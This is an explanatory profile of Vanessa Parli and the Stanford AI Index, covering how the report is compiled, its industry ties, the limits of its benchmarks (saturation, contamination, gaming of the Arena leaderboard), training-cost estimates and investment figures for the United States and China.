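# Vanessa Parli and the Stanford AI Index

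## Who is Vanessa Parli, and how is the AI Index made?

The AI Index is an annual report of data on artificial intelligence. Its nine chapters cover research, technical performance, safety, the economy, science, medicine, education, government policy and public opinion. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) publishes the report, and the ninth edition appeared in April 2026. Vanessa Parli is a managing director at HAI. She sits on the steering committee that oversees the Index and is one of its named authors.

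A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. OSWorld, for example, is a set of everyday computer tasks, and a system's score is the share it completes. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Parameters are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its output.

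### Origins of the Index

The AI Index is older than Stanford HAI, the institute that publishes it. The first edition came out in 2017, according to HAI's *About*, and HAI dates its own founding to 2018. The idea for the Index came from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, which HAI now also administers. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz traces that study to a 2008 and 2009 panel on the long-term future of AI, whose questions proved too large for a single inquiry. Horvitz proposed a century-long program, and Stanford accepted it in 2014. According to AI100, a standing committee of experts recruits a new study panel every five years, and each panel answers the same standing questions. The third panel's report came out in November 2026.

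AI100 offers expert judgment twice a decade, while the Index supplies figures almost every year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index* page lists no 2020 edition among its past reports, which is why the ninth report came out in the Index's tenth year.

Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) counted 114,497 downloads of the 2025 AI Index by September of that year, and 440 news stories in the first week after its release. In the same report, Parli called the Index "a compass for policymakers, researchers, and the public". Most people who see its figures in the news will never open the Index itself, which is more than 380 pages long, so what they learn from it depends largely on who selects the figures and how.

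### Parli's career

Parli has a bachelor's degree in industrial engineering from Arizona State University and a master's in engineering management and computational mathematics from Johns Hopkins University. Before Stanford, she worked in management consulting. In her profile on the website of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), she writes that she used statistics, machine learning and data science to advise government agencies, biotech firms and nonprofits. She says the work centered on "making complex methods accessible to decision makers", a description that would also fit the Index.

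Parli was associate director of research programs at HAI in 2023. She was director of research programs in August 2024 (Stanford HAI, 2024) and director of research by July 2025. HAI's annual report for the 2024–25 academic year already lists her under her present title, managing director of programs and external engagement.

Her duties changed along with her titles. According to an older staff biography, Stanford HAI's *Vanessa Parli*, she was in charge of HAI's grant programs, research meetings, student groups and "state of AI" reports (AI100 and the AI Index). Her current profile still lists the AI Index, now alongside industry research partnerships, executive education and policy engagement. It no longer lists the grants, which she may have passed to someone else.

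### The grant programs

HAI's grants fund Stanford faculty to do AI research that crosses departments. In late 2026, Stanford HAI's *Grants* page listed a total of more than $60 million for 600 projects and more than 415 faculty members. Most awards are small.

A seed grant gives a team up to $75,000 for one year to get first results on a speculative idea. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* requires two pages on the idea and a third on the ethical and social problems that might follow from it. Reviewers look at novelty, the team's credentials, the mix of disciplines and the likely benefit to society, and a separate panel reviews the page on ethics. In the round announced in Stanford HAI's *Collaborative Coding, Better Scaling, Health Tracking* (2026), 272 teams applied and 29 won, about one in nine. The winners shared $2.17 million, so nearly every team must have received the full amount.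 One is building an early warning system for childhood pneumonia in Ethiopia. Another is testing whether language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) become predictably better at simulating human opinions as they get larger.

Hoffman-Yee grants are much bigger. The philanthropists Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Michelle Yee fund them, and a winning team gets up to $500,000 in its first year. For the 2026 round, teams sent in two-page letters of intent by January 28. A review committee chose which teams could submit full proposals and told them in March, and the proposals were due on April 28. Stanford HAI's call for applications, *2026 Hoffman-Yee Grant*, asked for bold work that existing funders would be unlikely to support, and encouraged projects to span at least two of the institute's three focus areas: human-inspired AI, tools that augment people, and the social impact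 of AI. HAI announced the winners on November 16. According to its *Hoffman-Yee Research Grants* page, seven teams in medicine, science, law and education won a total of $3.5 million, which works out to the first-year maximum for each.

The winners then compete again for further funding. They present their work to HAI's directors after six months. At the end of the year they give a talk at a public symposium, submit a progress report and sit for a private interview, and some of them receive up to $2 million more over the following two years. Most teams are eliminated in the first round, before their projects have produced anything. HAI chose six teams from 39 in 2024, and five of the six went on to win the larger sum, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Research Teams Receive New Hoffman-Yee Grant Funding for 2025*.

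Much less is known about how well the programs work. According to Parli's older biography, her team analyzes their effectiveness to improve collaboration inside and outside Stanford, but the biography includes no method or results. The team probably uses the final reports that all seed grant recipients must submit to HAI within thirty days of finishing, which cover findings, publications and applications for further money. HAI also publicizes successes. One seed grant helped produce Coteach.ai, a platform that adapts middle-school mathematics lessons, and the Gates Foundation later gave the project $400,000. Such a case doesn't show how much the grant contributed. To measure that, HAI would have to compare the teams it funded with similar teams it turned down. It turned down 243 teams in the seed round announced in April 2026 alone.

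### How the report comes together

The steering committee sets the Index's direction. In 2026 it has eighteen members, and its leaders are Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Raymond Perrault of SRI International, a nonprofit research institute. Three members also help run HAI: its director, James Landay; its executive director, Russell Wald; and Parli.

A small staff compiles the AI Index. Sha Sajadieh is editor-in-chief and Loredana Fattorini is research manager. They work with five affiliated and student researchers, including Nestor Maslej, who led the 2025 edition. HAI describes the job as tracking, collating, distilling, and visualizing data, and much of the work is assembling figures that other organizations have produced.

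Seven organizations supplied data for the 2026 edition, according to the acknowledgments in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026):

- Epoch AI, a research group, keeps the database from which the Index takes its counts of notable models.
- Quid, a data analytics company, supplies investment figures.
- LinkedIn and Lightcast hold data on skills, hiring and job advertisements.
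- GitHub hosts open-source software projects and can count them.
- McKinsey, the consulting firm, surveys companies on their use of AI.
- Zeki tracks the movement of AI talent.

Specialists then contribute to individual chapters, with 11 named for the science chapter and 39 for the medicine chapter. The staff credit them for "data, analysis, advice, and expert commentary", without distinguishing those who supplied data from those who shaped the argument. Some data suppliers also work on the chapters that use their data. Five of the six people whom the staff thank for McKinsey's data also contributed to the chapter on responsible AI, which covers safety, fairness, privacy and related matters.

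Human researchers write the text. They used OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to refine and copy edit their drafts, and they disclose this in the report. HAI publishes the report with the data and images for every chart.

Parli is listed fifth of 23 authors, after Sajadieh, Fattorini, Perrault and Gil. Three researchers follow her, and then the rest of the committee in alphabetical order. The first five are the only people who contributed to all nine chapters and the only contributors to the introduction, so her place probably reflects regular work on the whole report rather than an honorary seat. Individual passages are unsigned, so a finding or statement in the Index cannot be attributed to Parli personally without other evidence.

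### Is the Index independent?

HAI makes independence central to its case for the Index. The introduction to the 2026 edition warns that much of the data on AI comes from "organizations with a stake in the technology's success", and offers the Index as the neutral alternative. HAI also calls the Index "an independent initiative" at the institute. Since three of HAI's leaders sit on the committee, this must mean independence from the AI industry rather than from HAI, but the Index has considerable ties to the industry.

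Five of the eighteen committee members work at companies. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, James Manyika works at Google, and Terah Lyons works at JPMorgan Chase. Juan Carlos Niebles works at both Stanford and Salesforce, and Yoav Shoham at both Stanford and AI21 Labs. All of these companies except JPMorgan Chase develop AI models. The other thirteen list only universities, SRI International or the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington.

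Of the five, Clark and Lyons did not contribute to any chapter. This is somewhat reassuring in Clark's case, because the 2026 edition puts Anthropic's best model narrowly ahead of its Chinese rivals as of March. But Niebles and Shoham contributed to the chapter on technical performance, which compares competing companies' models, and Manyika contributed to the chapters on science and the economy.

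Stanford HAI says in general terms that it takes funds from industry. Its article *Stanford AI Scholars Find Support for Innovation in a Time of Uncertainty* (2025) lists individual donors, philanthropic organizations, industry partners and government grants, and says Google provides researchers with cloud computing credits. In the same article, Parli called partnerships between universities, government and industry "essential to driving innovation that benefits society". The 2026 edition of the Index shows its supporting partners' logos but no amounts. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026), a summary on the outside website Business Data Solutions, names the partners as Google, OpenAI, the US National Science Foundation, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Quid and the Indian technology company Infosys. That list does not come from HAI's own text, so it needs some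 caution. If the list is right, Google and OpenAI, which both develop frontier models, help pay for a report that compares such models.

Quid would then both support the Index and supply data for it. Quid also has a commercial use for the report. Its *2025 AI Index Report* page offers that edition for download and describes it as "Developed in partnership with QUID". Other data suppliers have interests too. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, owns GitHub and LinkedIn, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI.

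HAI also cultivates companies as an audience. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) calls the Index an independent source in its introduction, and the same sentence mentions briefings for Accenture, IBM, Wells Fargo and Fidelity. HAI ran executive courses for Accenture in Abu Dhabi and Singapore that year. Parli now manages both the industry partnerships and the Index.

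None of this is evidence that a company has altered a figure, and there are safeguards. The staff name their suppliers and contributors, so readers can see where conflicts of interest might lie. Anyone can download the data behind a chart and recalculate it. Most committee members have no listed company post. The index also publishes findings unfavorable to the industry. Stanford HAI's 2026 edition reports that frontier developers, including Anthropic and Google, are disclosing less about their models, and that outside tests do not always confirm the developers' own results.

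Readers can easily catch arithmetic mistakes in the published data. Checking the records behind LinkedIn's or Quid's totals is much harder, because the companies keep them. Readers also can't tell from the spreadsheets which comparisons the committee decided to leave out, and a member's employer or a sponsor would have the most influence over decisions like these. It would help to disclose how much each supporter gives and when a committee member with a company post must step aside. The front matter of the 2026 edition contains neither disclosure.

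## What do benchmark scores show about AI progress?

The AI Index tracks what AI systems can do mainly through benchmarks. For each benchmark, the staff look up the best score any system reached that year and compare it with the previous year's best and with the human baseline, which is the score people reach on the same test.

Because some tests are much harder than others, the staff convert the scores to a common scale. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), the second chapter of the latest edition, gives the formula:

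Relative score = (best model's score ÷ human baseline) × 100%

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the top score in 2025 was 93%, about 115% of the human experts' score of 81.2%. On OSWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks, the best model completed 66.3% of tasks and people completed 72.35%, so the model reached about 92% of the human rate.

This scale lets the staff put image recognition and programming on the same chart, but the people who set the human baselines vary widely. Computer science students set the baseline for OSWorld, while on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with diagrams and tables, the staff compare models with the best human expert. Reaching the human baseline is therefore a much greater achievement on some tests than on others.

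### Saturation in 2023

In *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation*, an April 2023 interview published by Stanford HAI, Parli said the AI Index team had examined more than 50 benchmarks and found minimal year-on-year progress on most of them. One was ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million images for systems to classify. The best accuracy was 91% in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 percentage points in 2022. Researchers call this saturation, meaning that top scores are so high that the test no longer separates one system from another.

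On other tests, AI already scored higher than people but could still improve. In the Visual Question Answering Challenge, the best model correctly answered 84.3% of open-ended questions about images, compared with about 80% for people.

The 2023 report included just over 20 of the benchmarks. Parli said the team left some out because their scores had hardly changed. That is sensible editing, but if the Index tends to drop tests once their scores stop changing, the remaining charts will make progress look more uniform than it is.

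Parli said ChatGPT did well on some benchmarks, but in actual use "it gives incorrect answers" and was still difficult to interact with. Most benchmarks tested a single goal, and she wanted tests that would show trade-offs, such as accuracy against bias or toxicity. If a developer made a model more accurate but also more biased, a test of accuracy alone would show only the improvement.

Parli gave HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) as an example of a better approach. It comes from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which is part of HAI. HELM tests a model on many tasks and scores it on fairness, toxicity, efficiency and robustness as well as accuracy. Parli also thought that numbers could not measure everything people want from these tools.

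Three years later, most of the tests in the technical chapter still produce a single score for a single goal. One exception is ResponsibleRobotBench, which gives a robot credit only if it finishes a task and avoids hazards such as fire. The best model did this 64% of the time. The staff also describe a growing case for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together, since many people use AI this way.

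### Harder tests fill up too

Researchers mostly responded to saturation by making tests harder. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, was followed in 2024 by MMLU-Pro, which has over 12,000 questions with ten possible answers each. Scores dropped, and differences between models became visible again. GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo, two OpenAI models, were one percentage point apart on the old test and nine on the new one. But by early 2026, the top fifteen models all scored 87% or more, and only about four points separated the first from the fifteenth.

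Scores on other tests approached the maximum even faster. ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, came out in 2025, and by February 2026 the best system scored 84.6%. MathArena uses newly released competition problems so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. Its top score rose from about 83% to 97% between November and December 2025.

Five tests account for many of the 2026 edition's best-known findings on capability:

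| Test | What the AI has to do | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real problem in a software project, given the code and a description of the problem | 76.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-level questions from dozens of academic subjects | 38.3% |
| OSWorld | Complete tasks on a computer, often using several programs | 66.3% |
| ClockBench | Read the time from images of analog clocks | 50.6% |
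| BEHAVIOR-1K | Control a robot doing household chores in a simulated home | 12.4% |

Some of these scores rose quickly. The best models had scored under 10% on Humanity's Last Exam a year earlier, and about 12% on OSWorld.

In the first of its top takeaways, Stanford HAI reports that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60% to "near 100% of meeting the human baseline" in one year. The technical chapter shortens this to "close to 100%". Both figures are relative to the human baseline and are easy to misread as the share of problems solved. The best model on the chapter's leaderboard, Claude 4.5 Opus, solved 76.8% of the problems.

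The robotics result has a similar problem. For BEHAVIOR-1K, researchers surveyed people about which chores they would like robots to do, then built 1,000 of them in simulated homes. At a 2025 competition, the winning team completed 12.4% of the tasks and scored about 26% with partial credit for unfinished ones. In the chapter's highlights, the staff call this a 12% success rate on "real household tasks" and contrast it with 89.4% on RLBench, which they describe as a software simulation. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, also refers to real household tasks. But both tests are simulations, and robots in real homes might do worse than 12%. RLBench tests short tasks, such as stacking objects, while BEHAVIOR-1K tests long chores that involve moving around a house.

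### The jagged frontier

People who can solve very hard mathematics problems can nearly always tell the time, but AI models often can't. In 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad within the time limit, which was enough for a gold medal. In March 2026, the best model on ClockBench read only about half of the clocks correctly, compared with 90.1% for people. (The staff give the model's score as 50.6% in the body of the chapter and 50.1% in the highlights.)

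Researchers call this unevenness the jagged frontier. The frontier is the boundary between tasks that AI can and can't do, and it doesn't match human ideas of difficulty.

When people misread a clock, they were typically off by three minutes, while the models' median error was between one and three hours. In a 2025 study that the staff cite, Fu and colleagues trained models on 5,000 artificial clock images. The models got better at familiar designs but still failed on distorted dials and thinner hands. Once a model confused the hour and minute hands, it also became worse at judging which way they pointed. More training images alone may not solve the problem, because the models seem to have difficulty combining several visual cues.

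A high rank on one test can be a poor predictor of performance on another. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on the Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The same model scored 8.9% on ClockBench.

### "Grading their own homework"

In an April 2025 interview for Tech Brew's *Here are 3 big takeaways from Stanford’s AI Index report*, Parli also said that AI companies were essentially "grading their own homework", and that no third party vetted their performance claims.

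The Index's staff take scores from leaderboards, public repositories and company announcements. Stanford HAI states that the Index "assumes that company-reported results are accurate", but outside tests do not always confirm these results. The same chapter gives several other reasons to doubt the scores, including developers' use of nonstandard prompts, which makes it hard to compare their models.

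A model's training data sometimes includes the test questions, which researchers call contamination. In 2025, critics said that Meta might have trained its Llama 4 model on test data and used special variants of the model to climb the rankings. Meta disputed this. Researchers can check how much a model depends on familiar material by disguising the problems. The staff describe a planning test in which the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 solved 19 of 45 block-stacking problems in their normal form, but only 3 after researchers scrambled the descriptions. OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 21 to 12.

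Public voting has weaknesses as well. Singh and colleagues, whom the staff also cite, argue that companies can distort the Arena's rankings by testing or swapping model variants without public disclosure. They also found that training on Arena-style data improves results on tests derived from the Arena. A model may therefore rank high partly because its developer adapted it to the site.

Finally, some test questions are faulty. The staff report "error rates up to 42%" on widely used benchmarks, with the highest figure for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. That figure is doubtful. It comes from Truong and colleagues, who look for unusual patterns in models' answers, flag suspicious questions and have experts review them. The Index's chart is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turn out to be faulty, not the error rate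 for the whole test. The staff may also have mistaken a count for a percentage, since 42 out of 50 is 84%, the highest precision they report for the method.

Parli's claim that no third party checks the companies' results was too sweeping even in 2025, and it is less true now. In the 2026 edition of the Index, Epoch AI supplies the scores for OSWorld and GPQA Diamond, and the testing company Vals AI supplies many of the finance and law scores. For SWE-bench Verified, the Index's staff used only results from models running in the same agent software, so that the scores would reflect the models themselves. METR, a research nonprofit, measures how long a task AI can complete. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests frontier models. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports on how well people can oversee them. But none of these groups checks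 every score that companies publish, so Parli's underlying complaint still holds.

In the same interview, Tech Brew asked Parli whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most intellectual tasks, might arrive sooner than people had thought. "It's very difficult to tell," she said. She said AI tools were improving "at a faster rate", but people debated whether benchmarks were the best way to measure human intellect.

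Her caution was reasonable, because benchmarks cover tasks that someone has chosen in advance and knows how to score. The clock results show that a model can pass many difficult tests and still fail at something simple. Higher scores can show that AI is approaching human ability on more and more tasks, but not how many important tasks the tests have missed.

### The cost of publishing once a year

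The 2026 edition, published on April 13, gave 38.3% as the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, but models had already passed 50% by then. The staff warn that newer models may have beaten the scores in the chapter. Readers can also easily mistake an old figure for a current one because the charts end at different dates. The series for Humanity's Last Exam ends in 2025, while some of the leaderboards run to February or March 2026.

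The choice of SWE-bench Verified was a bigger mistake. Epoch AI notes in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) that OpenAI had declared the benchmark of little value in February. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Two months later, the Index used SWE-bench Verified as the main evidence of rising capability in its first takeaway, without mentioning either problem there.

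METR's work shows how much AI can improve between editions of the Index. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow roughly tenfold in the year between editions.

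A time horizon can keep growing for as long as researchers can find longer tasks, whereas a percentage score hardly shows further progress once a model is close to 100%. But METR's tasks are largely about software, and the 27-hour figure applies to tasks with checkable answers. Succeeding half the time is also not reliable enough for many jobs.

Models improved just as quickly at mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of original problems that can take experienced mathematicians hours or days. The Index gives a top score of 31.3% at the end of 2025 on Tier 4, the hardest part, and its staff point out that the test's creators meant it to stay difficult. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, had predicted 32% on FrontierMath by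 the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. The Index's 31.3% and Todd's 94% may cover different parts of the benchmark, so they don't necessarily show a rise from one to the other.

### Is AI progress slowing down?

The first takeaway of the 2026 AI Index is that AI capability "is not plateauing" but accelerating. Seven months later, the third AI100 panel seemed to take a gloomier view. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports the panel's view that developers are running short of new, high-quality data and that computing power for frontier models costs too much. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the twelve-member panel. One member, Toby Walsh, also sits on the Index's steering committee and contributed to its technical chapter.

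The Index measures what AI can do, while the panel's warning concerns scaling, one way of improving AI by using ever more data and computing power. The panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years. According to Smith's (2026) summary of the report in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, limits on data and computing power are now shifting the frontier toward reasoning and "inference-time compute", which means letting a model do more computation when it answers a question. The panel also expects smarter algorithms and smaller models to play a larger part, so capability can keep rising even if scaling gets harder.

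The Index was right that AI had not plateaued, but its evidence didn't fully support that conclusion. SWE-bench Verified was a poor test, and some of the other figures in the same takeaway, such as the share of organizations using AI, don't measure capability. METR's time horizons and the FrontierMath results are much stronger evidence, but nearly all of it came after the Index went to press.

The AI100 panel may be right about data and costs. Benchmark results can't settle the question, because they don't show how much of a model's improvement comes from larger training runs and how much from longer reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, models that reason before answering tend to rank higher than standard versions, which gives some support to the shift the panel describes. But if scaling is running into limits, those limits had not visibly slowed AI's progress by November 2026, and the panel did not predict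 that they would. It called the pace of the past five years unprecedented and said that if it continues, the next five should be just as surprising.

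## Who builds frontier AI, and what does it cost?

Companies built 93 of the 102 AI models from 2025 that the Index counts as notable, according to Stanford HAI. Universities built two alone and five jointly with companies. The staff call the models on the list "notable frontier models" in the first takeaway of the 2026 edition, but a model can be notable without being one of the most capable.

### What makes a model notable

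Epoch AI lists a model if it advanced the state of the art, has historical significance or attracts many citations. Its researchers pick the models by hand. Stanford HAI warns that the list doesn't cover all AI development.

The criteria probably favor companies. Citations take years to build up, so most models from 2025 must have qualified through their results, and beating the best results on general tests usually takes a great deal of computing power. A university team could do excellent work on a small model for a single scientific field and still not qualify. Industry's dominance is clearest in general-purpose AI, while the AI Index reports that most foundation models for science, which other researchers can adapt to their own problems, come from collaborations across sectors.

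Epoch also keeps adding older models, so the count for a past year changes from one edition to the next. In the 2024 edition, the count for 2023 was 87 models, with 51 from industry, 15 from universities and 21 from joint projects. In the 2026 edition, a chart of how developers release their models shows 119 for the same year.

It is not even clear whether the number of notable models rose or fell in 2025. The staff say it fell from 2024, but the chart of release types shows 98 models for 2024 and 102 for 2025. Epoch has not classified every model by release type, which may explain the mismatch if the chart is missing several models from 2024.

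In the national totals, Epoch credits a model to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there, so an international project can count more than once. For 2025, the United States has 59 models, China 35 and South Korea 8. Canada, France, Hong Kong, Singapore and the United Kingdom have one each. These add up to 107, five more than the number of models.

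### Industry's share

Industry's share was about 60% in 2023, nearly 90% in 2024 and 91.2% in 2025. It looks as if companies suddenly took over the field, but they were already involved in most of it. Counting joint projects as well, companies had a part in 72 of the 87 models listed for 2023, or 83%, and in 98 of the 102 for 2025, or 96%. Much of the change came from companies building models without university partners. (The comparison is rough, because Epoch has added so many models for 2023 since then.)

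In April 2025, Wired published an article on the Index, *The AI Race Has Gotten Crowded—and China Is Closing In on the US*. Parli noted in it that academic AI research was flourishing and improving in quality, according to Stanford HAI's list of articles and press coverage, *All Work Published on Industry, Innovation*. That can be true even though universities produce so few notable models, because Epoch counts finished models. If a university develops a new training method or a better test, its total doesn't rise, even if every company adopts the work.

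A few companies dominate within industry too. OpenAI released 20 notable models in 2025, Google 14, Alibaba 11, Anthropic 7 and xAI 5. These totals don't measure the size of each company's effort, since a modest update counts the same as a model that took a year to build. Google has released the most since 2014, with 193 models, followed by Meta with 87 and OpenAI with 60. Stanford and Tsinghua University lead the universities with 26 each.

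### How to estimate the cost of training

The usual estimate covers the computing power for a model's training run:

Training cost = number of chips × hours × rental price per chip-hour

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days at $2 per chip-hour. (These numbers are invented.) Ninety days is 2,160 hours, so the run takes 21.6 million chip-hours and costs $43.2 million. One of HAI's $75,000 seed grants would pay for less than four hours of that run.

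Developers often don't disclose how many chips they used or for how long. In those cases, Epoch estimates the total computation, either from what it knows about the hardware or by counting the arithmetic operations that a model of that design would need for its training data. It then divides that total by the number of operations a chip actually completes in an hour to get the chip-hours.

If neither approach works, Epoch can infer the computation from benchmark scores, by comparing the model with others whose computation is known. This is the weakest method because it assumes that models with similar scores took similar amounts of computation, so it will overestimate the cost of an unusually efficient model. Researchers also can't use such an estimate to study how much computation improves scores, because the estimate already assumes a relationship between the two.

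Errors in the formula's inputs multiply. If the number of chips, the hours and the price are each 20% too high, the cost estimate is 73% too high.

The method also leaves out a lot:

- salaries
- the cost of buying or preparing data
- experiments and failed runs before the final one
- the computing power needed to answer users' questions after release

For a company that owns its chips, a rental price is only a stand-in for what it paid for hardware, electricity and buildings. The estimate is useful for comparing training runs, but the full cost of developing a model can be much higher.

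The 2024 edition of the Index used estimates of this kind to show how quickly training costs had risen. It put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at $191 million. The original 2017 transformer, the design most language models build on, cost about $900 to train.

### Did secrecy end the estimates?

The research chapter of the 2026 edition has no section on training costs. Developers' secrecy may well be the reason. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have withheld parameter counts, training data sizes and training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Developers' transparency scores have also fallen.

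But secrecy can't fully explain why the staff don't give training costs. They still chart the computation used to train notable models through 2025, and they point out that outsiders can estimate it without the developer's help. They also estimate that training xAI's Grok 4 emitted 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. Anyone who can estimate a model's emissions has most of the information needed for a rough cost estimate. The staff may have decided that cost estimates were too unreliable to print, or that other measures were more useful, but they don't give a reason in their discussion of notable models.

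The economy chapter now has a section on what AI companies spend on computing power each year. Annual spending can include the experiments and failed runs that the old estimates left out, but it doesn't show what any particular model cost. The 2024 edition's comparison between GPT-4 and the first transformer would be impossible with annual totals.

### What the investment figures count

The Index's best-known money figures measure deals. They come from Quid and appear in the economy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026):

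| Figure for 2025 | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Global corporate investment | $581.7 billion | Private investment, mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings |
| Global private investment | $344.7 billion | Private financing, such as venture capital, for AI companies that have received over $1.5 million since 2013 |
| US private investment | $285.9 billion | The American part of the private total |
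| Chinese private investment | $12.4 billion | The Chinese part of the private total |

Both global totals more than doubled in a year. The corporate total includes $214.4 billion in mergers and acquisitions, and much of this money doesn't pay for new AI. When one company buys another, the buyer pays the previous owners, who can spend the money on anything.

The totals also miss some spending on AI because they count only deals. Google and Alibaba can fund research out of their profits, which involves no deal, and neither does most spending on data centers. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by four Federal Reserve economists, describes a boom in American investment in data centers and the chips inside them. The economists found that the boom has also pushed up the price of inputs such as memory chips.

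Estimates of private investment depend on who compiles them. Crunchbase, another company that tracks startup funding, counted $211 billion for AI in 2025, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *How much money is going into AI*. Quid's total is 63% higher. The companies probably differ over which businesses count as AI companies and which deals to include, so a year-to-year change means little unless both figures come from the same company.

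Most of the money goes to a small number of companies. The average private deal was worth $66.5 million in 2025, up 46% from 2024, but 86% of the 5,181 deals with a disclosed value were worth less than $50 million. Twenty-eight deals exceeded $1 billion, and OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round, more than three times the total private investment in China.

### Chinese state money

Private investment in AI was about 23 times as large in the United States as in China in 2025. Stanford HAI warns that this comparison probably understates Chinese spending, because Quid's figures do not include government guidance funds, which Chinese authorities set up to earn a return and advance the state's priorities. Between 2000 and 2023, these funds invested an estimated $912 billion across all industries, including $184 billion in AI companies. Lynch gives only the $912 billion figure, which readers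 could easily mistake for spending on AI.

Since 2013, private investors have put $757.3 billion into American AI companies and $131.8 billion into Chinese ones, a ratio of nearly 6 to 1. In a rough calculation, adding the $184 billion to China's total lowers the ratio to about 2.4 to 1.

The true ratio could be higher or lower. The two sets of figures cover different years, and a guidance fund may have taken part in deals that Quid already counts. The calculation also omits American public money. There is no estimate of what the funds spent in 2025, although China announced a $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies that March. The United States almost certainly invests more, but 23 to 1 isn't a reliable measure of the two countries' total effort.

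### The trillion-dollar figure

In November 2026 HAI published an update to the Index, *The Jagged Edge of the AI Boom*, which puts AI investment above $1 trillion. This figure is comparable to the 2025 total of $581.7 billion only if it covers the same four kinds of deal over a single year. In that case, investment would have grown by more than 70%, which is possible given that it more than doubled the year before.

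AIAIAI.FYI adds private funding for AI to the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. By its figures, the total for 2025 was $587 billion, almost identical to Quid's corporate total, though the two measure very different things. In the first three quarters of 2026, private funding came to about $488 billion and the four companies' capital spending to $497 billion, for a total of nearly $1 trillion.

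It's hard to tell how much of such sums goes to AI, because the four companies' filings don't separate AI from other uses of data centers. Some money may also be counted twice if a startup raises funds from investors and pays a cloud provider for computing power, and the provider spends that income on more data centers. Anyone quoting the trillion-dollar figure should say which kinds of spending it covers and over what period.

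### How close are the United States and China?

Despite the difference in private investment, the best American and Chinese models get similar scores from users. In its takeaways, Stanford HAI puts the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026. The figure comes from the Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers. The site turns these votes into ratings much like those in chess, so a model gains more points for beating a higher-rated opponent.

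Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), the web page for the latest edition, gives 1,503 points for the top American model and 1,464 for the top Chinese one. The American lead is 39 points, or 2.7% of the Chinese score. The percentage doesn't mean much because ratings of this kind have no natural zero, so only the differences between them matter. If the site added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the lead would fall to 1.6%, but predictions about which model would win a vote would stay the same.

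It is more useful to convert the gap into votes. On the standard chess scale, the formula is:

Expected share of votes for A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

With these two ratings, the American model should win about 56% of the votes against its Chinese rival, excluding ties, which is a small advantage. According to SmarterX, which advises businesses on AI, the leading models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of each other. The gap between the countries was therefore somewhat larger than the gap among the four American companies.

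HAI's accounts of the race are not quite consistent. In the takeaways, the staff write that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025, but according to the web page's description of the chart, American models led throughout. The staff also write in the takeaways that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 "briefly matched" the top American model in February 2025, and a tie would be hard to see on a chart.

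Lynch writes that China appears to have nearly erased the American lead. That fairly describes the votes, but people vote on prompts they choose themselves. Several models can answer an easy question well, and voters may not notice a mistake in the answer to a difficult one. Two models with similar ratings could differ greatly on long or specialized work.

### DeepSeek and the open-weight models

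"Scarcity drives innovation," Parli said of DeepSeek in an April 2025 interview with Tech Brew. American export controls had restricted Chinese companies' access to the most advanced chips, but DeepSeek still produced a model that could compete with the best.

Some evidence in the Index supports her view. American models have generally used more computation in training than Chinese ones, while the difference in ratings is small. The staff caution that they can't fully confirm the comparison for recent years, because American developers have not reported their training computation.

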